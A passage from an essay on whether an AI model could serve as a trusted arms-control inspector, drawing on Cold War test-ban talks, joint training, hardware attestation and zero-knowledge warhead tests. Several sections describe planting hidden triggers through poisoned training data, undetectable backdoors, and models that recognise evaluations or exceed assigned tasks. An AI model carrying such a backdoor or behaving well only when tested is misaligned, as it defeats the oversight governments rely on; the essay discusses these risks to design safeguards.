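Baker and colleagues therefore judge a verification system by its weakest part, since a rational cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. Suppose p is 0.99 at declared sites but 0.3 at hidden ones, and the state is the same one as before, which gains 10 by cheating, faces a response with probability 0.2 and would lose 100. Its expected loss from cheating is about 20 at a declared site, which is enough to deter it, but only 6 at a hidden site, so it gains by cheating there. It would still gain if p at declared sites rose to 0.999.

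## Whether states could trust an AI inspector

Evidence of a violation has little effect unless other governments believe the inspector who reports it. In the nuclear test-ban talks that opened in Geneva in October 1958, American, British and Soviet negotiators started from a joint expert report on how to detect a test. They then argued for years over who would operate the instruments.

### "No neutral men"

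*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, a history of the talks, describes each side's opening design for the organisation. The Western powers feared that the East could obstruct it, so they wanted an international staff under a single chief executive. With few exceptions, the organisation would act by majority vote or automatically, on technical criteria fixed beforehand. The Soviet Union wanted citizens of the host country to run each control post, with one "controller" from the other side, and all important decisions to require the agreement of all three powers, because the East feared that the West could turn the organisation against it.

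By February 1959 the negotiators were planning 180 posts around the world. The Soviet Union now offered to admit four or five foreign supervisors to each, but it rejected international staff even for posts in India, Sweden and Mexico. According to The Press' *Deadlock at Geneva* (1959), Soviet delegates asked how they could be sure that international staff would not make false accusations against their country or cover up cheating by the United States and Britain. Under the Western plan, posts in non-nuclear countries would have a staff that was one-third American and British, one-third Soviet and one-third neutral. Two years later, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Disarmament Prospects II*, the two sides still disagreed about whether the head of a post had to be a citizen of the host country or had to be a foreigner.

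For a while Moscow accepted a single neutral administrator at the top, but in the spring of 1961 it demanded three instead, one each from the Communist bloc, the West and the uncommitted countries, each with a veto. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had first proposed this "troika" in September 1960 as a replacement for the UN Secretary-General. Time's *Russia* traces the idea to the Congo crisis, in which Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld had manoeuvred the Soviets out of the country. The Press' *Hopes Fade At Geneva* (1961) quotes what Khrushchev told the columnist Walter Lippmann that April: "while there are neutral countries there are no neutral men". He repeated this to President Kennedy in Vienna in June.

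The objection was partly tactical. Kennedy told congressional leaders after Vienna that the Soviets had lost interest in a test ban, according to a memorandum printed with the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the summit. The department's *Telegram 2888 from Moscow, May 24* records that Khrushchev had told the American ambassador in May that he would accept any kind of control once the West accepted his plan for general disarmament. He would probably not have made that offer if he believed that no inspector could be fair. He also called the control posts spying organisations, and making their staff impartial would not have resolved that complaint.

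Still, he had a real grievance over the Congo, because Hammarskjöld had to interpret broad instructions there. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, expected the same of any arms inspectorate. Governments often use vague wording to cover their disagreements, so the staff would have to use their own judgement. An AI inspector's judgement would be easier to examine, because both sides could run it on thousands of invented cases before signing and see how it interpreted each doubtful clause. But its interpretations would still depend on choices made in training it, and a suspicious government would want to know who had made them.

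### Each side's own observers

The American strategist Thomas Schelling suggested a way round the problem in *Arms Control* (1960). The United States and the Soviet Union would each set up a "special surveillance force", which would watch the enemy at the enemy's own invitation and instantly report home through channels that its government knew to be authentic. Neither government would have to believe a neutral official or the other side. Schelling designed the force to calm crises in which each side feared that the other was about to strike, not to enforce a treaty.

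He explained the reasoning in another essay of the same year, reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005). Enemies can share an interest in avoiding war without trusting each other, and admitting their distrust may make that interest easier to recognise. He noted that ancient despots had exchanged hostages, drunk from the same glass, and swapped spies so that authentic information would get through.

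Finkelstein applied similar reasoning to treaties. If each side inspects the other with its own trusted people, it has less to fear from sabotage and incompetence, it can judge how reliable the reports are, and nobody has to negotiate over staffing, budgets or voting. He thought this would work if the parties were few and fell into two camps, and if inspection did not go too deep, since Americans would rather admit an international team to their electronics companies than a team of Communists. The West had already accepted part of this argument in its draft treaty of April 1961, under which only Britons and Americans would have staffed the technical teams inspecting Soviet territory, and vice versa.

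AI makes Schelling's arrangement much cheaper. A second human inspectorate costs as much as the first, but a second AI model reading the same satellite images and meter data needs only more computing power. AI could also ease Finkelstein's worry about depth, because a foreign program running under guard on a company's premises intrudes less than a foreign team.

However, two national models would produce two verdicts, which becomes a problem once a penalty depends on them. If both models must report a violation, a state can protect itself by building a model that never reports one against it. If one report is enough, its rival can have it penalized at will. A third model could break ties, but someone would have to build it, and Khrushchev's objection would apply to the builder.

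Rivals could instead agree on a single model and each install a copy in their own building, which was impossible with a human official like Hammarskjöld. Both copies would receive the same sensor data, digitally signed so that neither side could alter it unnoticed. They should then give the same answer, and a mismatch would reveal that somebody had tampered with a copy or its input. (Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so engineers would have to make the arithmetic identical or allow a small tolerance.) But identical copies share any bias in the original, so the two governments would still need a reason to trust how the model was made.

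### Training data and weights

A model can be biased even if no one tampers with it. If most of its training images of concealed weapons sites come from American intelligence archives, they will mainly show how America's rivals hide such sites, and the model may become much better at spotting Chinese or Russian methods than American ones. Each side should therefore contribute examples and examine the other's, and both should compare the model's error rates on each country's territory before adopting it.

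Deliberate tampering is harder to find. A party could add training examples that teach the model to report "no change" whenever a certain pattern of vents appears on a roof. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) planted a hidden trigger in language models with about 250 documents. The number needed barely rose with model size, up to the largest model they tried, at 13 billion parameters. Their trigger only made the models produce gibberish, a much cruder effect than making an inspector miss specific changes. Still, no human team could find 250 bad items by reading through millions.

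Joint training protects the next step. Both sides load the same data and code onto their own machines. Each picks a secret random number and publishes a digital fingerprint of it. Once both have published, they reveal the numbers and combine them to set the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. They then run the training separately and compare weights at regular intervals. This doubles the computing required and doesn't protect against poisoned data that both sides have already accepted.

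Publishing the finished weights lets every member of the treaty test the model for itself. However, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can hide a backdoor that no feasible amount of testing will uncover. For some simple kinds of model, even inspecting all the weights does not reveal it. The result applies when one party controls the training, which joint training is meant to prevent. Governments therefore have good reason to insist on taking part from the start, and to refuse a model trained without them even if they can examine it freely.

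Open weights also help states cheat. A state with its own copy can privately test millions of disguises until one passes, which no human inspector would allow. The parties could keep the weights in joint custody, but then they would lose the safeguard of each running its own copy. A reasonable compromise would combine the shared model with Schelling's idea. Each side would also keep a secret model, with no legal standing, and could use its alarms as grounds for requesting a visit. A cheating state could not test its disguises against its rival's secret model.

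### Hardware and sensors

Even a trustworthy model can run on compromised hardware. The usual safeguard is attestation, in which a device produces a signed statement about which software it is running. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip, which the manufacturer usually puts there. A government that relies on attestation is therefore trusting the chip's maker, and often the maker's government too.

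China has shown how little a government may be willing to trust foreign technology. In July 2025 the US government cleared the way for Nvidia to resume selling China the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with American export controls. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and said that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology as mature. It published no evidence that any H20 contained such functions. Nvidia denied that the chip did, and its chief security officer, David Reber, later published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Within two weeks Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20.

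China also wanted to promote its own chipmakers, so the accusation may have been partly commercial. Either way, Nvidia had no quick way to disprove it, because a buyer cannot search tens of billions of transistors for a hidden circuit. The episode is a problem for treaty designers, some of whom would like to build similar location checks and remote shut-off into AI chips. A Chinese official who objected to those functions as a customer would probably object more strongly if an American-made chip also reported on China's compliance.

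If each side runs its copy of the inspector on its own domestically made chips, neither needs the other's attestation. Devices at the monitored site are harder to trust, because one side's equipment has to work on the other side's premises. A low-tech solution is to use parts simple enough to examine. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built a radiation detector around a processor from 1975. The processor has only a few thousand transistors and was not designed with arms control in mind. Such a chip can take a measurement and sign it, but it is far too weak to run a modern AI model.

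The parties can check complex devices by random sampling. The host supplies more devices than the treaty needs, the inspecting side picks some at random, and its engineers take those apart in their own laboratory. Suppose there are 10,000 devices and the engineers always recognise a tampered one.

| Tampered devices out of 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
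| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 95% | about 300 |
| 5 | 14% | about 4,500 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Sampling works well against a scheme that needs many tampered devices, such as falsifying the records of a whole data centre, but badly against one that needs only a single tampered camera at one gate. The engineers will also not always recognise tampering when the other side knows more about chips than they do.

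Sensors can also mislead when they are working properly. The host might replay last month's video to a camera, or heat an empty building. The Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights over other members' territory, is a precedent for sharing control of sensors. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that the observed country may inspect the aircraft beforehand to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, or may supply its own aircraft. A treaty on AI could similarly let each side mount its own camera next to the other's, so that anyone faking a scene would have to fool both cameras.

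Companies are beginning to build hardware for this kind of work. The engineering firm Amodo describes its own pilot on a rack of Nvidia chips in a mid-2026 post, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The system taps the network and recomputes work to check what the chips did. The same technique could confirm that an inspector is running the agreed model, because an altered model would eventually give different outputs. Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks verification devices, controls the test plan and publishes the failures. Published failures are better evidence for a distrustful government than a vendor's assurances, though Beijing would presumably want its own people on the team.

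### Updates and the people who maintain the system

Finkelstein described an endless race between detection and evasion, so an AI inspector that was never updated would gradually become useless. But each update could introduce a bias that the original lacked.

Reproducible builds deal with part of this. The supplier publishes the update's source code, each side compiles it independently, and both check that the results match bit for bit. A match proves that the program they are about to install came from the code they reviewed, but not that the reviewers understood that code. New weights would have to go through joint training again.

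The treaty must also settle who approves an update. If both sides have to approve it, a state that has found a blind spot can refuse every update that would fix it. If a majority can impose an update, a state that loses the vote is in the position Khrushchev feared. In the Geneva talks the Soviet Union insisted on vetoes over the control organisation's budget and the choice of its chief, and Finkelstein saw that either veto could legally cripple inspection. An AI inspector would depend on electricity, spare parts and security patches, and a party could withhold any of these on a plausible pretext.

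Relying on technicians to supply these things would revive the original dispute over staff. There would be far fewer of them than at 180 control posts, and the system can require two people from rival states to approve any change together. But these few people would have access to everything, which would make them more tempting to bribe or threaten than thousands of staff who each know a little.

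### Proof and testing

Formal verification might reduce the need to rely on these people. It means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, not only the inputs someone thought to test. The term is unrelated to treaty verification. Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. Proving the correctness of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

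Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to transform these economics, because an AI can make unlimited attempts at a proof while a small, separate program rejects every invalid one. This was happening by October 2026, when Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs. The guarantees are narrow. One establishes that single-threaded test programs built from a library for a certain family of chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

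Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, which makes the method attractive to the weaker of two rivals. The weaker side could write its own checker and run the stronger side's proofs through it. Checkers can be faulty, however. A search with a Claude model found seven ways to make Rocq, a leading proof system, accept a proof of a false statement, although Kleppmann had thought it virtually impossible to sneak an invalid proof past a checker. Rocq's developers fixed the faults. Two checkers written independently would be safer than one.

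With an AI inspector, the parties could prove some properties of the ordinary software around the model, such as that nobody can erase an alarm from the log or install an update without both signatures. They could not prove that the model's judgements are sound, because a proof needs an exact specification and no one can write one for "this building is a disguised data centre". Engineers train neural networks on examples for tasks like this because they cannot write down the rule.

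That leaves testing as the main evidence about the model's judgement, and testing has become less convincing. Finnveden and colleagues worried that a system might behave well only in tests. Since then, AI agents have exceeded their assigned tasks, and developers reported in 2026 that their models increasingly recognised tests. OpenAI reported more signs than before that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being evaluated, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026).

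How much this matters depends on the kind of AI inspector. A general-purpose agent that reads a company's emails receives plenty of context that might reveal a test. A narrow model that only compares two satellite images receives very little, and testers can insert doctored images into its live feed without changing anything else. Governments would do well to use narrow models wherever they are good enough, and to keep testing them after the treaty enters into force.

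### When one side knows more

All these checks are easier for a government with first-rate AI engineers. The more skilled side can hide a flaw that the other side's experts would miss, and can find flaws in the shared model and keep them secret. Even if both sides follow the same procedure, they will not be equally certain of the result. Most other treaty members could not check the system themselves and would have to rely on an ally or hired experts.

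The parties could reduce the gap by dividing the work unequally. If the weaker side builds the inspector and the stronger side audits it, the weaker side can trust it because it built it, and the stronger side can rely on its own skill to check it. The auditor might still find a blind spot and say nothing, so the weaker side would need its own private model as a safeguard. Both sides could also agree to use a simpler model than the best available, and accept that it will miss some violations, so that both can understand it.

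Joint research would narrow the difference in knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification is one of the more suitable areas for rivals to work on together, though they warn that a partner could plant backdoors in jointly built infrastructure. They note that in the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of its permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Chinese and Western researchers have since begun to write about the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) discuss how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would trust, but caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing.

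Equal certainty may be too much to ask, since earlier arms treaties did without it. Finkelstein thought the final question about the test ban was how much risk the parties would accept, and that the risk of undetected Soviet tests had to be weighed against having no Soviet obligation. By that standard, an AI inspector has to be more trustworthy than the alternatives, which are human inspectors, rival intelligence agencies or no treaty.

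How much doubt a state can tolerate depends on what happens if the doubt proves justified. Let r be the chance that a rival has rigged the inspector, B the state's gain from a treaty with an honest one, and H its loss if the inspector is rigged. Compared with having no treaty, joining is worthwhile if

(1 − r) × B > r × H, or r < B / (B + H).

Suppose B is 10. If a false finding only starts a diplomatic argument, H might also be 10, and the state should join even if it puts the chance of rigging at almost 50%. If a false finding triggers a crippling penalty that nobody can stop, H might be 100, and the state should refuse unless it puts the chance below about 9%. A government could therefore reasonably accept an AI inspector that only reports its findings but reject the same system as the trigger for automatic enforcement.

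## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Khrushchev's complaint about spying applies even to honest inspectors. An inspector who visits a factory to count one type of missile also sees the other types, the machines that make them and the guards at the gate. AI could increase the risk of spying, because software can extract more information from a photograph or a power reading than a person can. It could also reduce the risk, because engineers can erase a program's memory after an inspection.

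### Too little and too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse unrestricted inspections because a rival would learn from them how to win a war or an arms race. The paper extends Fearon's puzzle about war to arms races, which rivals could also avoid by agreeing at once on the settlement that the race would produce. Rivals are usually thought to fail to agree because they fear secret cheating, but a state can dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

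In their model, one state, the host, may try to arm in secret while its rival watches. Each attempt costs the host k and succeeds with probability a. The rival notices an attempt with probability p, which rises if the host admits inspectors. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the host keeps the deal if

[a + p × (1 − a)] × S ≥ a × T − k.

S is what the two sides save by avoiding the arms race, and the rival can offer the host all of it as a reward for complying. T is how much better off the host would be if it armed successfully than if the deal collapsed. The left side is the reward the host can expect to lose by cheating, either because it arms successfully and its new weapons become obvious or because the rival catches it first. The right side is what the host can expect to gain by cheating.

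If S is 20, T is 50, k is 1 and a is 0.2, the deal holds as long as the rival has at least a 31% chance of noticing each attempt. If the host's engineers are twice as likely to succeed, the required chance rises to 92%. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement.

The security requirement sets a maximum level of openness, because inspectors must not learn so much that the rival would do better by attacking, or by building the right counter-weapons, than by keeping the deal. If inspection in this example became unsafe for the host above 50%, the two states could reach an agreement in the first case. In the second case, no level of openness would satisfy both of them, so they would go on arming although both would prefer a deal.

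If inspections leaked no secrets, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the rival would immediately see the host start arming and could respond as fast as it would without a treaty, so signing would leave it no worse off. The penalty for cheating is the end of the deal, which the rival has its own reasons to impose, so no outside body needs enforcement power. For a treaty between two strong states, protecting secrets might therefore do more good than building an enforcer.

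That conclusion depends on generous assumptions. The model has only two states, so neither can leave punishment to a third. It also has no false alarms. Coe and Vaynman expect that a modest number of them would change little but that a high rate would make deals harder to sustain.

### What states were protecting

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, where spies and newspapers could follow its progress. An aircraft factory could switch from airliners to bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspectors. Britain refused inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard", since France might then stop believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

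The test-ban talks turned into an argument over how many inspections the Soviet Union would allow each year. Seismographs outside the country could pick up many underground explosions there but could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. It had once asked for 20 visits a year and by late 1962 was asking for eight to ten. On 19 December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three visits, along with three unmanned seismic stations on Soviet soil. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had indicated that two or three visits would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. The Americans came down to seven in early 1963, but the Soviets would not go above three.

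The difference between three and seven visits mattered for detection. Suppose there were 100 ambiguous tremors a year and ten of them were secret tests. Three visits chosen at random would have a 27% chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven would have a 53% chance. Four extra trips to remote earthquake zones seem unlikely to have revealed many more Soviet secrets. Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins in April 1963 that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three and felt humiliated when Washington asked for more. Kennedy needed the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. Espionage probably explains why the Soviet number was so low better than it explains why the two sides didn't settle on a number in between.

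That August the three powers signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could monitor from outside. It did not ban underground tests. Coe and Vaynman's theory would predict this outcome.

Their strongest example in favour of inspection is the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could lose track of the missiles' mobile launchers. The United States at first demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have seen its stealth technology, radar and industrial processes. The negotiators settled on a narrower American plan, which gave inspectors access to one production plant and put a sensor there that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted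 ones.

Soviet leaders changed their minds too, after deciding that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence. In her 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, Jane Vaynman argues that the uncertainty created by political change, such as new leaders or social unrest, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary. Better instruments may therefore go unused until a government wants to use them.

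The worst case is Iraq, where the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched for banned weapons after the 1991 Gulf War while the United States was trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at places tied to Saddam's safety. These included his palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his bodyguard. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

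Iraq's leaders had good reason to worry that inspections would expose their secrets. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that the CIA penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used visits to coordinate with coup plotters. According to American press reports in early 1999, US agents had also hidden antennas in the relay equipment for UNSCOM's remote cameras, which monitored weapons sites, and used them to intercept Iraqi military communications. Meanwhile, the US government took Iraq's obstruction as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

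Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the 2003 war would not have happened. The first claim is persuasive, but the second is less so, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998 and a clean inspection report might not have changed that.

AI looks difficult to inspect. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, emphasise how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply it is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need close access, and if the technology is deeply embedded, close access exposes a great deal. Both conditions hold for a data centre that is used to train commercial models and to plan air raids.

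### Information barriers

Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that sees everything and reveals only whether the state is complying. UNSCOM was supposed to play roughly this role, but a member state's spies infiltrated it. Weapons scientists have tried to use a machine instead.

A warhead's radiation would show an inspector that it is real, but it also contains clues to the warhead's design. An information barrier keeps the detector's measurement inside a sealed, shielded box. A small computer in the box checks the measurement against agreed criteria, such as whether the object contains plutonium and whether there is more than a certain amount. It may instead compare the measurement with a stored one from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The box then shows a green or red light and deletes the data.

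Even a light that shows only yes or no reveals a little information. If inspectors could choose the threshold, they could ask whether the object held more than 4 kilograms of plutonium, then 3, then 3.5, and soon know the mass almost exactly. The treaty therefore has to fix the questions beforehand.

A bigger difficulty is that neither side trusts the box. The host fears that it secretly stores or transmits the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged it to show green for anything. Each would like to take it apart, but the host can't let the inspector examine it after it has measured a warhead, and the inspector can't be sure that nobody has altered it since the last examination. Glaser, Barak and Goldston warn in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that these barriers make inspection systems much more complex and may reduce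 confidence in future agreements. The detector with a 1975 processor was an attempt to make such a box simple enough to check.

Information barriers are nevertheless the most mature remedy. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on them together from 1996 to 2002. Britain and Norway later built a prototype, but as of 2026 no treaty uses an information barrier to confirm that a warhead is real.

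### A test that never records the secret

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid measuring the secret at all. They borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces a checker that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Their statement is "this warhead is identical to that one". The test sends a beam of neutrons through the object, as in an X-ray, and counts how many come out at each point:

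1. The host takes a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine and works out how many neutrons would reach each detector behind it.
2. The host secretly preloads each detector with the count needed to bring the total to a fixed number, such as 5,000. The preloads form a kind of photographic negative of the warhead.
3. The inspector randomly chooses which set of preloaded detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the warhead under test.
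4. Both sides expose the objects to the beam and read the totals.

With three detectors instead of hundreds, the numbers might look like this:

| Detector | Neutrons through a genuine warhead | Secret preload | Total | Neutrons through an altered one | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,200 | 3,800 | 5,000 | 1,200 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 3,400 | 1,600 | 5,000 | 3,900 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 800 | 4,200 | 5,000 | 800 | 5,000 |

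A genuine warhead produces a total of 5,000 at every detector. The inspector could have predicted this without seeing a warhead, so the result contains no information about the design. If the host has removed some material from the warhead, detector 2 shows an excess. Neutron counts vary randomly by about 70 around a total of 5,000, so an excess of 500 is very unlikely to be chance. The host has to build the same kind of random variation into the preloads, because otherwise the scatter in the totals would reveal how many neutrons had passed through the warhead.

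A dishonest host could prepare a second negative to match a fake warhead. But the inspector randomly chooses which negative goes behind which warhead, so half the time the fake's negative ends up behind the genuine warhead and the cheating is exposed. The chance of cheating successfully falls to one in four after two rounds and one in 32 after five. Glaser (2015) gives the inspector's confidence as 50% after the first round and 95% after the fifth.

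The method leaks information when an object doesn't match the reference. The totals show where and by how much the two differ, so an honest host that mounted a warhead slightly crooked could expose part of its design. The inspector also has to trust that the reference warhead is genuine. One way to get a credible reference is to pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile and guard it from then on. The detectors require less trust than a computer because they have no electronics to tamper with. They contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them.

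*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) used calculations to show that the test could detect missing material. *Resolving the Information Barrier Dilemma* (Philippe, Glaser and colleagues, 2014) planned the next steps, and in 2016 the Princeton group demonstrated the method on arrangements of metal cubes. That is still a long way from handling live warheads at a military base. The test also shows only whether two objects match, so it would be of no use for deciding whether a laboratory's research is defensive.

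### An AI that sees everything and is then erased

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov et al., 2025) proposes using an AI model as the trusted third party for questions like that one. The design restricts the model's inputs and outputs, controls where information can flow, and keeps the model from remembering anything between uses.

In an arms inspection, the two governments would first agree on the model, the question and the permitted answers, perhaps "compliant", "not compliant" and "unclear". They would load the model onto a computer with no outside connection, in a shielded room at the site. The host would supply its laboratory notebooks, purchase orders and emails. The model would read them and give one of the three answers. Engineers would then erase everything.

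The rival could also give its own secrets to a sealed model. Intelligence agencies often hesitate to reveal evidence of cheating because the evidence would show how they got it. The model could compare an intercepted message with the host's records without showing either side the other's material, which an information barrier can't do.

Cryptographic methods already let two parties compute an answer from their data without revealing it to each other, but these methods are slow for large models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites a system promoted for taking only five minutes to produce one token, a fragment of a word, with a model of 7 billion parameters. The sealed model runs at ordinary speed, but its users have to trust the seal instead of a mathematical guarantee.

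Although a single answer from a list of three reveals very little, repeated answers can reveal a lot. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to locate a building anywhere in China to within about nine square kilometres, so the treaty would have to limit the number of questions as well as their content. The time the model takes, or the power it draws, could also leak information from the room.

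Erasure is easier to arrange if the host keeps the computer, because any surviving data stays in the building where it started and the host can shred the machine. The inspector then has the harder problem of making sure that the host has not swapped the model or the chips beforehand. Joint training and random sampling of hardware could partly solve this. The host could also leave out some documents, or plant text in others to steer the model towards "compliant". Any bias built into the model would be hard to notice in a one-word answer.

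A verdict without reasons is also a political problem, because the accused state can't rebut it and its allies can't judge whether to believe it. Governments that doubted the "Yellow Rain" evidence would hardly find an unexplained verdict more convincing. But explaining the verdict would start to reveal the secrets that the arrangement was meant to protect. A sensible treaty might therefore allow a finding of "not compliant" to lead to a visit by human inspectors, who would work under agreed restrictions and could gather evidence fit to show to others.

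This is the least developed of the three remedies. Shumailov and colleagues describe possible uses and show that models can already solve some simple, classic cryptographic problems in this way. But solving such problems among cooperative researchers is very different from examining a weapons laboratory whose owner is trying to cheat.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Digital zero-knowledge proofs could help verify compliance with a limit on AI training. A developer could publish a digital fingerprint of its training records, then prove that the records add up to less computing power than the treaty allows, without revealing them. Checking that the records were true would still require meters and network taps. The proof's reliability would also depend on the mathematics behind it.

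In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, a newer family of methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They reported their findings to the US government and are withholding their methods. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*, notes that neither the companies nor the government has named the affected standards or said whether the attacks break or only weaken them.

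In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred from the list of algorithms that the US National Security Agency wants organisations to look for in their systems that the widely used 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers thought. The list also includes pairing-based cryptography, on which many of the most compact zero-knowledge proofs rely. On 6 December, the Ethereum Foundation warned that today's computers could attack the system behind privacy applications such as Tornado Cash (Abrams, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*). Tornado Cash uses zero-knowledge proofs to let people withdraw money without revealing which deposit was theirs.

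The main danger for a treaty would be that a state able to break the proof system could forge a proof that it had complied when it had not. The secrets behind earlier proofs would usually be safe, because the common designs do not rely on the failed assumption to hide them. Encrypted inspection data is more exposed, since a rival could have recorded it years ago and might now be able to read it. Attestation is also at risk if a chip signs its statements with a vulnerable algorithm, and replacing keys built into hardware takes time.

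None of this discredits zero-knowledge proofs in general. The warhead test relies on neutrons and a random choice, so no advance in mathematics can help anyone forge its result. Cryptographers have also built digital proofs from hash functions, which produce digital fingerprints. These proofs are longer but avoid elliptic curves. Anthropic's separate papers on lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum standards, give some reason for caution about the replacements, but Valsorda calls that result completely theoretical.

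The announcement does more damage to trust between governments. The US government knows something about these weaknesses that most other governments do not. A Chinese negotiator who was offered a cryptographic verification scheme would have to consider whether American agencies could already forge its proofs, and could not find out from published research. Treaty designers can reduce the risk by requiring two unrelated methods for each proof and making either one easy to replace.

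### What no device can hide

Inspectors can use a sealed box to check a warhead without seeing its design, but they must still know which building to visit. They also see the roads, guards and power lines around it.

Iran has had particular reason to worry that inspections could expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal provided for close monitoring of civilian reactors and centrifuge plants but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Access to those bases could have given the United States targeting information. On 12 June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

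Iranian officials accused the agency of preparing the ground for the attack. Iranian media also alleged that the agency had passed on the names of nuclear scientists, citing documents that Tehran said it had obtained from Israel. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, denied that its reporting had provided a basis for military action and said that inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency in early July.

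Western governments had known about the main sites for years, so the attackers did not need inspectors to find them. But the bombing gave Iran a strong reason to keep any new location secret. In the following months, Iran did not tell the agency where it was keeping its roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. If it had, it would have had to assume that Israel might find out, however honest the inspectors were.

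A state can limit how many locations it reveals. It could give inspectors a digital fingerprint of each entry on a list of 40 sites and let them choose four entries at random to open. The other 36 would stay secret, and the state could not change them afterwards. But if one of the 40 entries were false, the inspectors would have only a 10% chance of choosing it. The list also would not help them find a site the state had left off.

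Disclosing an object's location does only temporary harm if the object can move. A mobile missile launcher can drive away after the inspectors leave, and Cold War satellites counted missile submarines in shipyards and ports without anyone having to reveal where they patrolled. A large data centre cannot move. Satellites can already find most of the biggest ones, so their owners would give up little by declaring them. But disclosing a military cluster that a rival has not found would permanently give away its location, and an inspector that reported only the location could still make the cluster a target.

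## How an automatic response would be triggered and carried out

Suppose verification works, and two rival states both accept the evidence that someone is training a forbidden AI model. Under most treaties, their governments would then argue about what to do. With automatic enforcement, governments have that argument while negotiating the treaty, before anyone has violated it. The drafters have to decide what triggers the response, which state is responsible for the violation, how long that state has to explain itself, what the response is, and what ends it.

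### From the trigger to the end of the penalty

The easiest trigger to automate is a measurable one, such as a training run that uses more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If the trigger is "an unacceptably dangerous model", somebody has to judge whether a model meets that description. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that uses both kinds. A developer that passed a threshold of computing power would automatically come under strict oversight, but a network of national AI safety institutes would decide whether the risks were serious enough to pause the work. Drafters can also let a member's complaint start the process, even if it is unjustified.

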